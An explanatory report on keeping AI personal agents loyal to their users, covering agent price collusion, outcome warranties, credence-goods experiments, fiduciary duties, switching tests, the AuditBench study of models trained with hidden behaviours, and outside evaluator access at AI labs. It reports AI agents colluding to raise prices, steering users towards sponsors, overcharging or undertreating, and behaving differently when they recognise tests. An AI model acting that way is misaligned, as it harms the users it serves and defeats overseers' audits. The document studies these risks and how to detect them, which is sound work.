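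Users of personal agents face a similar problem whenever they compare what agents tell them instead of what the agents achieve. Even an accurate price can distract from the rest of a deal. One agent might bring the owner of the family business an offer of $1.5 million and another an offer of $1.4 million, but the first sale might leave the owner liable for the company's old debts. If owners choose by price alone, suppliers will build agents that get high prices and concede the other terms.

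A user could ask another AI to assess the whole deal, but AI judges have biases. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng found in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) that models such as GPT-4 rated their own summaries above others that people considered equally good. Shashwat Goel and colleagues found in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) that AI judges also favour models that resemble them. So if someone asks ChatGPT whether a Dot or Muse did better, it may favour its own supplier's agent. A judge from a third supplier would be safer, though it could share the other models' blind spots.

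### Making collusion harder

Economists have designed versions of yardstick competition that still work when firms try to collude. *Yardstick competition, franchise bidding and collusive incentives* (Chong and Huet, 2006) describes two, one by Laffont and Martimort and one by Tangerås. Both assume the worst case, in which firms can sign a secret, enforceable contract and pay each other to keep it. The regulator then chooses rules that make such a contract unattractive, which sacrifices some efficiency. In Laffont and Martimort's version, the regulator can also exploit the firms' difficulty in getting honest information from each other.

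Such schemes suit a water regulator better than the owner of a family business. The regulator in Chong and Huet's model, for example, doesn't know a firm's true costs but does know how likely each possible cost is. A user rarely knows that much about what a superhuman agent could achieve.

**Rewarding the agent that exposes another.** Chong and Huet consider two firms with identical costs that report them to a regulator. Both profit if both exaggerate, but if only one does, the regulator can tell who lied and reward the honest firm. Suppose each firm gains $100 a year by exaggerating. A reward of just over $100 is enough to break up an arrangement that would have lasted a year, but one that would have lasted ten years requires a reward of more than about $1,000. A reward that large may make it profitable for a firm to claim that costs are low when they aren't.

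Users of AI agents can avoid such false claims by rewarding only binding offers. If a second agent brings a buyer who is committed to paying $1.5 million, the owner doesn't have to trust the agent. Making the reward large enough is harder. A supplier that breaks a tacit truce could lose income from millions of users, and no single user can compensate it for that. A regulator might be able to, or a large consumer organisation could offer the winner all of its members' business for several years. Chong and Huet find that auctioning long contracts in this way usually makes collusion harder, because each firm is tempted to take the whole market, but can make it easier when firms are very impatient.

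An agent can't punish a rival for a better offer it never learns about, so the user can keep each agent's proposal secret and not say which agent won. But secrecy also removes some of the pressure to compete, as in the earlier example of two agents that couldn't see each other's options. A reasonable compromise is to tell each agent the best price so far without saying who offered it. With only two agents, though, each will know that any better offer came from the other.

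**Using different kinds of agents.** *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how far various groups of AI sellers raised prices above the competitive level. Most of the agents ran on DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model. "Patient" agents were instructed to care about long-run profit.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
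| One patient agent and one that cares only about immediate profit | 10% |
| Two agents with unequal access to data on past prices | 7% |
| A patient agent and a Q-learner | 2–8% |
| A larger and a smaller model | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Differences in goals, data and type of algorithm all reduced collusion, but a difference in size did not. The larger model tended to set a high price and the smaller one followed. The difference in ability may therefore do little to protect a user who compares a leading agent with a weaker one from a similar family. The result for three agents also fits Dijkstra and colleagues' finding that adding a third equal firm doesn't necessarily reduce collusion. Five agents nearly restored competition, but a market with a handful of leading suppliers may not have five independent ones.

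Keppo and colleagues also found that GPT-5-mini responded to instructions to avoid collusion. But the suppliers who write those instructions would profit from collusion.

### Would superhuman agents collude more easily?

There are good reasons to expect superhuman agents to collude. GPT-4 raised prices within 300 rounds without any special training, whereas Q-learners needed far longer. An agent that understands its rivals better should need even less time, and it might signal to them in ways that no human auditor would recognise. Two agents built on the same model may be able to predict each other without signalling at all. The students in Tilburg had only 50 rounds in which to recover what they gave up by not cheating, while suppliers with millions of users could deal with the same rivals thousands of times a day. A single betrayal would then gain a supplier very little compared with what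 it could lose afterwards, and it would have more to lose if the headroom were larger.

But greater ability also makes it easier to cheat on a cartel. A supplier could quietly give its users slightly better deals, attract its rivals' customers and disguise the reason. Capable agents also don't always keep prices high. With the same instructions, GPT-5.2 earned profits about halfway between the competitive and monopoly levels, while GPT-4 had come close to the monopoly level. In Tran and Yu's simulated trading market, GPT-5.5 behaved almost exactly as expected under competition. These are only a few models in simple markets, and they don't show a clear trend in either direction.

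Whether suppliers can sustain collusion will depend largely on how well they can see what their rivals' agents achieve. Sellers that post prices publicly can spot a rival's price cut immediately, but a personal agent makes most of its deals in private. If a consumer organisation tested agents and published every result, it would help users choose, but it would also show each supplier whether its rivals were still holding back. The organisation could reduce this risk by publishing averages after a few months, which would still tell users which agents had served people best.

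## Warranties that promise results

When rival agents may be colluding, or no rival is good enough to serve as a check, the owner of the family business could ask the supplier to guarantee a price. In an outcome warranty, the supplier promises that its agent will achieve a stated result and pays compensation if it doesn't.

The supplier could promise a fixed sum, a margin over a benchmark, or a price as good as the best rival's. If it has to make up the whole difference, the owner never ends up with less than the promised amount. The supplier also gains nothing by diverting so much that the price falls below the promise, because it would have to pay back every extra dollar it took. But it can keep whatever lies above the promise. In the sale where the agent could have got $1.6 million, the limits are:

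| Promise | Amount promised | Most the agent can divert before its supplier has to pay |
|---|---|---|
| As good as the best human adviser | $1.0 million | $0.6 million |
| 20% above the best human adviser | $1.2 million | $0.4 million |
| As good as a rival agent's offer of $1.4 million | $1.4 million | $0.2 million |
| A fixed sum of $1.5 million | $1.5 million | $0.1 million |

If the supplier had promised a price 20% higher than the best human adviser could get, the $1.3 million sale would have exceeded it by $100,000 and the supplier would have paid nothing.

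Giving the supplier a share of the gains sets no minimum, though it does reward a higher price. But a supplier that earns 30% of everything above $1.0 million would still make more from the side deal, as it would with an open 30% fee. Each diverted dollar reduces its share by 30 cents, so it profits whenever it receives more than 30 cents of that dollar. A 100% share would remove the incentive to divert money but leave the owner with only $1.0 million. The owner would get more if the supplier paid for its share in advance, but then the supplier would more or less have bought the business.

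An insurer can back any of these promises, which protects the owner if the supplier can't pay.

### What triggers payment in real AI warranties

One of the simplest warranties covers Fin, a customer service agent sold by the software company Intercom. Under the terms in *What is the Fin Guarantee?*, Intercom pays $1 million if Fin resolves less than 65% of a customer's conversations. Only customers in North America or Europe with more than 250,000 conversations a month can apply. Intercom says its studies found that human staff resolve 65%, so it is promising that Fin will do at least as well as people.

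Intercom also offers every new customer a refund of up to $1 million if they are dissatisfied within 90 days and have used Fin for at least 250 paid conversations. The owner of the family business was satisfied, so this offer would not have helped.

Insurers back similar promises by other companies. In March 2026, The Royal Gazette's *Insurers begin covering AI mistakes as adoption spreads* described a policy from Mosaic and Munich Re that covers up to €15 million in losses when an AI system misses an accuracy target its provider guaranteed to a customer. Mosaic's examples include valuing a property to within 10% of its final sale price, catching 95% of defects in a factory and identifying 98% of fraudulent transactions. Munich Re also insures Barker, which values luxury goods for lenders and pays the difference if a valuation is wrong.

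These targets work because the right answer usually becomes known later and the AI only predicts it. An agent that both valued and sold a house could meet the first target perfectly by valuing it at $460,000 and selling it for that price, even if another buyer would have paid $500,000.

A scenario in Armilla's *Purpose-Built AI Liability Insurance* is the closest match to a personal agent. In it, a procurement firm's agent falls below its target for order accuracy and places clients' orders with the wrong suppliers. The insurer covers the clients' claims for their extra costs. An agent that picked an acceptable supplier because the supplier paid a commission might still count as accurate.

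Most other insurance for agents covers harm. One startup's policies could pay out if an agent leaks customers' data or misquotes tax information, according to Fortune (2025). The National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks* describes a policy that the insurer Cowbell plans to sell from January 2027. It covers agents that exceed their authority, act without required approval, expose data or produce inaccurate or unsafe output. An owner who expected $1.0 million and received $1.3 million would have no such incident to report.

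Limits on compensation can weaken even a demanding promise. The sample terms in One80's *AI Software Performance Warranty* (2024) give the vendor time to fix the problem first and cap the payment at the annual cost of the AI model. For a Dot at $20 a month, the cap would be $240. Suppose the supplier promised $1.2 million for the business but diverted $500,000, so that the owner received $1.1 million. Full compensation would be $100,000, but under this cap the supplier would pay $240 and keep the rest of the $500,000.

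Tax software companies have long promised to match the best rival's results. TurboTax's *Tax Return Lifetime Guarantee* refunds the price of the software if another method gets the customer a larger tax refund. According to TurboTax, the customer must first obtain that larger refund by filing an amended return. The customer gets the missing money from the tax authority, but only after a rival has redone the work. The sale of a business cannot be amended, so a seller could not recover a shortfall this way.

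FreeTaxUSA's Maximum Refund Guarantee excludes differences caused by the credits or deductions claimed. If a rival found a deduction the software had missed, the guarantee would therefore not apply, even though finding deductions is one of the main things a better tax adviser does.

### Can competition over promises reveal the best result?

Despite these gaps, warranties have advantages. The owner can check whether the supplier kept its promise by comparing the sale price with the contract, without having to understand the agent or prove what it intended. A warranty also covers losses from carelessness, which a rule against disloyalty would not. A guaranteed minimum is especially valuable to a family that will only ever sell one business.

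In 1981 the economist Sanford Grossman argued that buyers could learn how good a product is from its warranty. A company whose washing machines rarely break can cheaply promise to pay for every repair, and it will do so to distinguish itself from worse manufacturers. Buyers will then suspect that any company promising less makes worse machines. The second-best company therefore has to promise as much as it can afford, and the same reasoning applies to the third-best company and each one after it.

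For AI agents, this argument implies that a supplier whose agent could get $1.6 million would promise $1.6 million, but it holds only if sellers lose something when buyers underestimate them. A washing machine company that seems mediocre has to cut its price. If the owner of the business takes a promise of $1.2 million to be the most the agent can get, they will still choose it over human advisers, and the supplier, which alone knows the agent can get more, can divert the other $400,000.

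The supplier must outbid its rivals. If the next-best agent could sell the business for $1.4 million, a promise slightly above that should persuade the owner, so the promise shows roughly what the runner-up can do. If two suppliers' agents could both get $1.6 million, the suppliers might bid each other up almost to that figure. Comparing promises is more convenient than having both agents try to sell the business, because buyers hear from only one of them. But public promises, like published test results, could help suppliers tacitly avoid competing with each other.

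A guarantee can be well below typical performance. Fin's average resolution rate has risen from 30% at launch to 76%, according to Intercom's *The Fin Million Dollar Guarantee*, but the company guarantees only 65%. For a customer with 250,000 conversations a month, the difference is 27,500. The gap has an innocent explanation, since some customers get harder questions than others and a supplier needs a margin for them. Intercom also has a reason to exceed its promise, because it charges by outcome and loses revenue when Fin does worse than expected, as its executives explain in Stripe's *Intercom on the evolution of value-based pricing for AI agents like Fin*. The published average is still a better guide than the guarantee to what Fin can do.

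### Credence goods

A driver whose car works again after a $900 repair may never find out whether a $100 repair would have been enough. Economists call such services credence goods, because the buyer can't judge their quality even afterwards and has to take it on trust. Hiring an agent to sell a business is similar, since the owner never learns what price the best agent could have got.

Uwe Dulleck and Rudolf Kerschbamer's 2006 survey of these markets describes two protections for buyers. Liability requires the expert to solve the customer's problem. Verifiability means the customer can see which service the expert performed, so the expert can't charge for a different one. An outcome warranty is a form of liability, and the list of actions that Muse gives its users provides some verifiability, but customers can't learn from either which service they needed.

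Researchers test these rules in a market game with four experts and four consumers. Each consumer is equally likely to have a big or a small problem and doesn't know which. Solving it is worth 10 to the consumer. A cheap treatment costs the expert 2 and solves only small problems, while an expensive one costs 6 and solves both. The experts post a price for each treatment, and each consumer either hires an expert or stays away and receives 1.6.

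With no rule, a selfish expert always gives the cheap treatment and charges for the expensive one. Competition should push that price down to 3, which leaves the average consumer with 2. Either rule should raise this to 5:

- **Liability:** The expert solves every problem at an average cost of 4, and competition brings the price down to 5.
- **Verifiability:** The experts charge 3 for the cheap treatment and 7 for the expensive one. They earn 1 either way, so they have no reason to choose the wrong one.

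### Language models as the experts

Erlei (2025), in *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, had human consumers play this game for real money, against either human experts or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Claude's instructions were to earn as much as possible for the person it represented. The table gives average total earnings for each group of four consumers and four experts:

| Rule | Consumers with human experts | Human experts | Consumers with Claude | Experts represented by Claude |
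|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.4 | 3.2 | 3.6 | 5.2 |
| Verifiability | 8.6 | 3.2 | 5.2 | 4.1 |
| Liability | 10.1 | 5.2 | 7.6 | 12.4 |

Four consumers would have earned 6.4 if they had all stayed away. With Claude as the expert, they earned more than that only under the liability rule.

But most of the benefit of liability went to Claude's side. Claude solved every problem and charged 8 each time, even for a small problem that cost 2 to treat. A consumer who hired it kept 2, compared with 1.6 for staying away. In the sale of the family business, too, the customer got the promised result and did slightly better than with the alternative, while the expert took most of the gain.

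That split could have been different, because liability guarantees that the expert solves the problem but doesn't control the price. When Erlei gave Claude records of 300 simulated AI markets, Claude charged 6 instead of 8 under liability. Consumers then earned 13.7 in total, more than they did with human experts.

In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) had the newer GPT-5.1 play both experts and consumers. In single-round games with liability, every consumer hired an expert, but experts with a selfish goal or no stated goal charged 8 regardless of the problem.

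The researchers also ran markets for 16 rounds without liability. Prices fell and most consumers began to hire experts, but experts with no stated goal still planned to give the cheap treatment for at least 87% of big problems. Verifiability didn't reliably help. When consumers could not recognise experts from previous rounds, it raised the share of possible gains that the market achieved from 13% to 34% in an earlier experiment with people, but lowered it from 47% to 9% for GPT-5.1 with no stated goal.

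One reason is that the AI consumers looked at how low the prices were, not at which treatment would earn the expert more. If an expert charges 3 for the cheap treatment and 5 for the expensive one, and earns 1 on the first but loses 1 on the second, a careful consumer would expect to get the cheap treatment every time. A user's own agent might also make the mistake of looking only at low prices when it hires other agents.

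Changing the experts' goals had a larger effect. When GPT-5.1 was told to maximise the combined earnings of expert and consumer, the markets achieved at least 84% of the possible gains under every rule tested over 16 rounds. But without verifiability, these experts charged so little that they lost money on average.

In another of Erlei's experiments, human experts could hand their decisions to Claude and choose its goal. With no rule in place, 80% of consumers hired an expert when they could see the chosen goals, compared with 66% when they couldn't, and the average consumer earned 2.9 instead of 1.7. The experimenter guaranteed that the displayed goals were the real ones, an assurance that users of commercial agents don't have.

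Liability is also more powerful in the game than it would be for the owner of the business. The rule can require a complete solution because a consumer can tell whether an expert has solved the problem. But the owner can't recognise the best possible price, so a warranty can only guarantee some lower figure.

### Bad luck, unmeasured goals and perfect results

Suppose the best price for the business depends on the market and is equally likely to be $1.2 million, $1.6 million or $2.0 million. A loyal supplier that promises $1.6 million must pay $400,000 in a bad market even if its agent did everything right. That costs it $133,000 on average. A disloyal supplier pays the same in a bad market but diverts $400,000 in a good one, so it breaks even.

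The disloyal supplier can therefore offer the same warranty for $133,000 less. The loyal supplier's warranty is worth the extra money, because its customers receive the full $2.0 million in a good market. But the owner cannot tell which supplier is loyal and will probably take the cheaper warranty. Promising a margin over human advisers instead of a fixed sum would reduce this problem, since a bad market would lower the advisers' prices too.

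A warranty can also make an agent neglect whatever the supplier hasn't promised. In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed that strong rewards for the measurable parts of a job can draw effort away from the rest. Fin's resolution rate is an example, because a lower rate may be better, as BTW Media points out, if the agent passes risky cases to human staff early. An agent that had to sell the family business for a guaranteed price might choose a buyer who planned to dismiss all the staff. The owner could add a condition about jobs, but would have to think of every such condition in advance.

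No court could enforce a supplier's promise of the best possible result without knowing what that result was. TurboTax comes close to making such a promise when it tells full-service customers that their tax expert "will find every dollar you deserve". But customers again have a remedy only if another preparer gets them a larger refund, and the remedy is again limited to the price of the service.

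Meta makes a more modest promise to Muse's British users. The UK's competition regulator had Meta change its terms to promise "reasonable skill and care", according to Media Drum World's *Meta’s Muse AI shopper* (2026), though Meta also acknowledges in the terms that Muse's output can be inaccurate and that its actions may not go as intended. To enforce this promise, a user would need evidence of how Muse carried out the task, because a disappointing result would not be enough.

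## Duties that govern how the agent decides

Meta's promise to its British users concerns how Muse does its work, so Muse could break it and still get a good price. A process-based loyalty duty similarly governs how an agent decides and who may profit from its decisions, so a supplier can breach it even when the user is delighted with the result.

If the supplier in the family-business sale had owed such a duty, it would have had to tell the owner about its possible contract with one of the buyers before the agent began to negotiate. It could not have kept any profit from the sale that the owner hadn't agreed to. It would also have had to keep records of whom the agent contacted and which offers it dropped, and show them to the owner on request. If it had broken these rules, the owner could have claimed disgorgement, which would have made the supplier hand over the $0.3 million it gained.

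That sum would be the same whether the best human advisers would have got $0.8 million or $1.25 million for the business. A court would need to know only that the side deal existed and what it was worth to the supplier, not that $1.6 million was possible.

However, disgorgement recovers only the supplier's gain, which can be much smaller than the owner's loss. If only a third of the diverted money reached the supplier, an owner who lost $900,000 would receive $300,000. To recover the rest, the owner would have to prove what the agent could have achieved.

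### Why the law forbids the position itself

In 1991 the legal scholars Robert Cooter and Bradley Freedman gave an economic reason for such strict rules. Someone who controls another person's property can often take some of it unnoticed, because the loss looks like bad luck. The law therefore forbids positions that create this temptation. The appearance of disloyalty is enough to break the rule, even without proof that anything was taken, unless the beneficiary agreed to the arrangement.

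Suppose the owner could win only by proving that another buyer would have paid $1.6 million, and had a 5% chance of discovering this. If the supplier had to repay only the $300,000 it took, it could expect to keep $285,000. To remove the incentive, it would have to owe $6 million when caught. If the undisclosed side deal is itself the breach, the owner only has to find the contract, and the chance of that might be 60%. Owing $500,000 would then be enough to deter the supplier.

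Even with a 60% chance of exposure, disgorgement alone leaves the supplier an expected gain of $120,000, because at worst it gives the money back. Courts can also make a disloyal agent forfeit its fee. With an open 30% fee, the supplier earns $480,000 from a loyal sale at $1.6 million, compared with $690,000 from the disloyal sale and the side deal together. If exposure costs it the whole $690,000, disloyalty pays better than loyalty only when the chance of exposure is below about 30%.

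Frank Easterbrook and Daniel Fischel saw less need for a special theory of fiduciary duties, which they regard as the contract terms the parties would have chosen. They argued in 1993 that a duty of loyalty replaces detailed terms that would cost too much to write. Their view could still support a ban on hidden side deals. An owner who couldn't check the agent would probably have asked for one, and the supplier might have accepted it because people will pay more for an agent they can trust.

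The two theories are more likely to lead to different rulings on small print. For example, the terms of service might vaguely permit the supplier to earn money from third parties. A court that sees loyalty as a contract term has more reason to enforce those terms, whereas one that worries about undetected taking has more reason to ask whether the owner understood what they were giving up.

### Stanford's four obligations

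In August 2026 Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI published a proposal for applying a duty of loyalty to AI agents. Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026), in *Designing Loyalty*, would place the duty on the companies that train an agent's model and the companies that offer the agent to users. The software can't bear the duty itself, because it has no legal personality and no money to pay a judgment. They doubt that American courts would impose the duty unprompted, since agency law expects the principal to control the agent directly, so they call for legislation. It would start with sectors such as healthcare and finance, and would create at least four obligations:

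1. **Disclosure:** Companies must disclose any material commercial relationship that could influence the agent, such as a referral fee.
2. **No harmful steering:** The agent must not steer users towards the companies' own products or partners in ways that materially undermine the users' interests.
3. **Limits on data:** Companies may use data from the agent's work only to carry out the user's instructions, unless the user gives informed consent to something else, such as model training.
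4. **Approval:** The agent must get the user's consent before certain high-stakes actions.

The first obligation would have required the supplier to reveal the side deal. The fourth would have made little difference, because the owner would gladly have approved a sale at $1.3 million.

The second is weaker than it looks, because showing that steering materially undermined the owner's interests requires knowing what the owner could otherwise have got. Genasci Smith and colleagues give the example of an agent that books an affiliated hotel without mentioning cheaper, better-reviewed ones. Anyone can check that case by looking up the other hotels, but the owner has no similar way to find the missing buyer.

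The third obligation avoids this difficulty. A lawyer who trades shares on a client's information breaches the duty of loyalty even if the client loses nothing. Genasci Smith and colleagues want the same rule to apply to a company that gathers competitive intelligence from its users' purchases.

They don't think disclosure is enough, because it helps only users who have an alternative and the time and skill to assess what is disclosed. In the book experiment, a warning and labels made little difference to what readers chose, which supports this view. Erickson (2026), in *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, suggests that an agent could decline to answer when a conflict is serious enough, and explain why.

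Erickson argues that a company takes on an adviser's responsibilities when it designs a chatbot to behave like a trusted adviser. This duty would cover a chatbot that recommends a lender but doesn't arrange the loan. The Stanford proposal might not, because it applies only when an agent acts with authority the user has delegated.

Genasci Smith and colleagues also expect private lawsuits to achieve little, because users can't see most breaches and usually lose only small sums. They want companies to report incidents to the Federal Trade Commission when an agent acts without authority, causes financial damage or departs seriously from its instructions. But nobody would think to report a sale that beat the best human advisers by 30%, even if the agent had been disloyal.

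### Checking payments, instructions and training data

Payments are the easiest thing to check, because a side deal normally leaves a contract and an invoice. An accountant can compare the companies that pay a supplier with the companies that supplier's agents choose.

It is harder to connect a transaction to the agent behind it. An agent often uses its user's own login details, so a bank or shop can't tell the agent from the user, and a court may have no record of which company was responsible. Genasci Smith and colleagues want agents to carry credentials that identify the user and the company in control, and list what the user has authorised.

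Payment records reveal less when a supplier benefits from data or from its users' dependence. An inspector could then read the agent's instructions and training data. Reading the instructions would have exposed the bias in the flight test, but not the one in *Loyalty Capture*, because nobody had asked for that bias. Training data can also hide a bias that shows only across many examples, such as a thousand sample conversations that each end with a reasonable purchase from the same partner.

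### Changing only who profits

To check an agent's loyalty directly, testers can give it the same task many times and change only which option pays its supplier.

Suppose an agent chooses between two pairs of shoes. If it picks the first pair in 50% of runs when the second pays a commission, and in 65% when the first pays one, the commission is influencing its choice. Testers can detect this without knowing which pair is better.

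The comparisons need enough runs, because chance alone can easily produce a difference of six points with 500 runs in each condition. With 10,000 in each, the margin falls to about 1.4 points.

For the family business, testers could invent a company and a thousand possible buyers, then move the supplier's side deal from one buyer to another. They should compare whom the agent contacts, how hard it bargains, and which offer it recommends. In Li's headphones test, the agent's questions were biased, even though its final recommendations looked reasonable.

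A test that only varies the size of a commission can miss favouritism. GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured the sponsor, but the size of the commission made almost no difference to its choices. Some interests are also hard to vary in a test. Testers can swap the names of two payment services, but they can't easily remove a model's knowledge of which company built it.

An agent may also recognise the test. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for hidden aims, says in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that its earlier work with OpenAI showed that models' awareness of evaluation affects their behaviour. One way round this is to run the test on real purchases, so that the agent has no artificial test to detect. A commission scheme like Shopify's could randomly change which products pay a commission in a small share of ordinary searches and give the results to an auditor. This would work for shoes,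 but probably not for family businesses, because no supplier's agent sells enough of them.

### AuditBench

Switching tests require testers to know which interest to switch. A broader audit searches a model for any hidden aim. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) measures how well such audits work, using 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours. These include subtly promoting itself, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions and trying to make the user emotionally attached. None of the behaviours involves a commission, although a supplier could profit from self-promotion or attachment.

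Each behaviour has four versions. The researchers taught the model the behaviour through either 3,000 sample conversations, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, or 40,000 documents describing it, and then used one of two methods to train the model not to confess.

The auditor was another AI, Claude Haiku 4.5. It audited each model 16 times with each set of tools. In each audit, it questioned the model and then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. The audit succeeded if any of the guesses was right.

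| Audit | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat plus the best tool | 58.0% |
| Chat plus a tool meant to make the model more honest | 22.3% |
| Average across tools, easiest models | 51.3% |
| Average across tools, hardest models | 22.2% |

With the best tool, a second AI wrote many openings, which the model continued as plain text outside the usual chat format. Tools that used the model's internals generally did worse. On the hardest models, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than about two points.

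Suppose a user thinks a model is equally likely to be biased or unbiased. If an audit catches 58% of biased models and never flags an unbiased one, finding nothing raises the chance that the model is unbiased to 70%. If it catches only 22%, the chance rises to 56%. Every model in AuditBench had a hidden behaviour, so the results don't show how often the auditor would wrongly flag a model without one.

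The auditor reliably found self-promotion through ordinary chat, because it showed up in the models' everyday answers. Behaviour that depended on the situation was harder to find. Some models gave only positive feedback to people who worked at Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. The auditor rarely discovered this through chat. A tool that made the model write the user's side of the conversation revealed it in 14 of 16 attempts on one version and 15 of 16 on another, because the model invented users who worked at Anthropic. An agent that favoured its supplier only in sales above $1 million might be similarly hard to catch.

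A real audit for loyalty would have some advantages. The auditor would know what kind of bias to look for, which would help because Sheshadri and colleagues found that thinking of the right explanation was harder than checking it. A newer model might be a better auditor than Haiku 4.5, and investigators with legal powers could demand the training data. But real biases may be harder to find than those researchers deliberately trained into a model, and Sheshadri and colleagues warn that tests on a single kind of model can create false confidence.

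### Outside assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI

In autumn 2026 two leading suppliers began to give outsiders more access. As late as 5 October, both wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to people who spoke to Reuters for *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*.

Ten days later, Anthropic announced that it had given six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, customer data, legally privileged information and the models' architecture remain off limits. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and company practices, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public. Other evaluators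 have less freedom, and those with the lowest of three levels of access need approval to publish.

Anthropic is also paying the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, though Anthropic has said pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*).

OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements with four organisations, which it describes in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The blogger thezvi quotes many of the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, and Transluce sets out its own terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

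| Assessor at OpenAI | What it examines | Some of the limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their developers' controls | Four months; cannot publish what staff say unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower scope than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's tests for problems such as deception and manipulation | Six weeks; cannot publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
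| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

OpenAI can ask Apollo and Transluce to remove confidential information from their reports, but both can say publicly how the removals affected their conclusions. Transluce takes no payment, and its full findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. By 4 December, Apollo's head of research had complained that OpenAI treated the job as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026).

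None of these organisations is explicitly tasked with checking loyalty to users. Apollo's announcement of its pilot is about models that subvert their alignment or control, although EconoTimes describes the pilot as a test of whether models might act against users. A model that diverted money to its developer because the developer wanted it to would not be subverting either.

Transluce's work comes closest, since tests for deception and manipulation could catch some disloyal agents. These tests could miss an agent that steers its user with true statements, as the models in the flight test did. METR's lack of access to Anthropic's customer data protects users' privacy, but it keeps METR from seeing records that might show a pattern of poor purchases. A team with METR's access could probably still run switching tests if Anthropic added them to the team's assignment.

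### Objections to loyalty duties

**People may not be able to review a superhuman agent's reasoning.** An agent that negotiates with thousands of buyers could drop one for a good reason that no human expert can follow. Its records might also be too long for anyone to read without AI. When METR staff and another researcher investigated a security incident involving OpenAI's models in 2026, they delegated much of their analysis to AI agents. Their report, quoted in Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), describes these agents as having "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers".

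Strict rules reduce the need to review an agent's reasoning. A court doesn't have to understand why an agent preferred a buyer if it finds that the agent's supplier had a hidden contract with that buyer. Switching tests don't require an explanation either, because they only compare the agent's choices. But neither the rules nor the tests help much against a bias that involves no payment and appears only in rare tasks.

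**The rules may block deals that users want.** A supplier that feared being held liable like the solicitor in *Boardman v Phipps* might tell its agent to avoid every buyer the supplier did business with, even if one of them would pay the most. Informed consent solves this for large transactions. For small ones, users won't want to approve every 60-cent commission, but they could agree in advance to one rate for everything the agent can buy. The agent would then have no reason to prefer one product over another at the same price.

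**A duty that nobody can check may make users less careful.** An owner who hears that an agent is legally bound to be loyal may not get an offer from a rival. That would leave the owner worse off, because a good rival offer protects them more than a duty that investigators rarely enforce. Regulators could reduce this danger by letting suppliers advertise an agent as loyal only if outsiders have tested it and published what they tested.

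### Combining a duty with a warranty

Suppose a supplier promises that its agent will sell the family business for at least $1.2 million, and the supplier also owes a duty of loyalty. The agent could have got $1.6 million.

| What the agent does | Sale price | Payment under the warranty | Disgorgement, if someone finds the breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misses the best buyer by mistake | $1.3 million | None | None |
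| Makes a more serious mistake | $1.1 million | $0.1 million | None |
| Diverts $0.3 million | $1.3 million | None | $0.3 million |
| Diverts $0.5 million | $1.1 million | $0.1 million | $0.5 million |

In the last case, the owner shouldn't collect both payments in full, because the $0.5 million alone would bring the total to $1.6 million. In the first case, neither remedy helps, though the owner might have a claim for carelessness if they could prove the agent should have found the better buyer.

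The owner needs only the contract and the sale price to detect and prove a breach of the warranty. Before the duty can be enforced, someone has to discover the conflict of interest, which took years at BlueCrest. Few users will discover a conflict by themselves, so enforcement depends on regulators, auditors and employees who come forward. Once a conflict is discovered, a strict rule makes the supplier prove that the owner agreed to it.

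A warranty costs the supplier money whenever the market does badly, even if its agent was loyal. A duty's costs are mostly records, audits and lost commissions. For an agent with 10 million users, a $50 million annual audit programme would cost $5 per user a year, but a small supplier might not be able to afford one.

A duty can also make warranties work better. In the earlier example of an uncertain market, a disloyal supplier could offer the same warranty for $133,000 less than a loyal one, because it diverted $400,000 whenever the market was good. If investigators found 60% of these diversions and made the supplier repay the money, its advantage would fall to about $53,000. If they made it repay the money plus two thirds for each diversion they found, the advantage would disappear, and a loyal supplier could offer the same warranty at the same price.

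## Laws that measure agents against people or the market

A bill before the US Congress would place duties of loyalty and care on personal agents. Senator Mark Warner released a discussion draft, the *AI AGENT Act of 2026*, on 29 June 2026 (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026). He introduced the bill on 21 July as S. 5051, without a co-sponsor, and it went to the Commerce Committee (U.S. Senate, 2026). It was still there when the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) summarised it, and it appears not to have moved since.

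The bill would let users send an agent of their choice to large online platforms, which the draft defines as those with more than 50 million American customers. Rival agents would be easier to compare, because a platform could no longer simply shut one out, as Amazon did with Muse. Agent suppliers would first have to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The draft counts people who run their own agents as suppliers, so the owner of the family business could register an open-weight agent and send it to the same platforms.

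In return for this access, agents would owe their users several duties. The duties Davis Wright Tremaine describes in the introduced bill are much the same as those in the June draft.

### The care of an "ordinarily prudent person"

The draft requires an agent to act with the care, skill and diligence reasonably expected of an "ordinarily prudent person" in a similar position. This standard would help users of today's agents, which still make mistakes that few sensible people would make. For example, an agent that paid a hotel twice its listed rate would probably be in breach.

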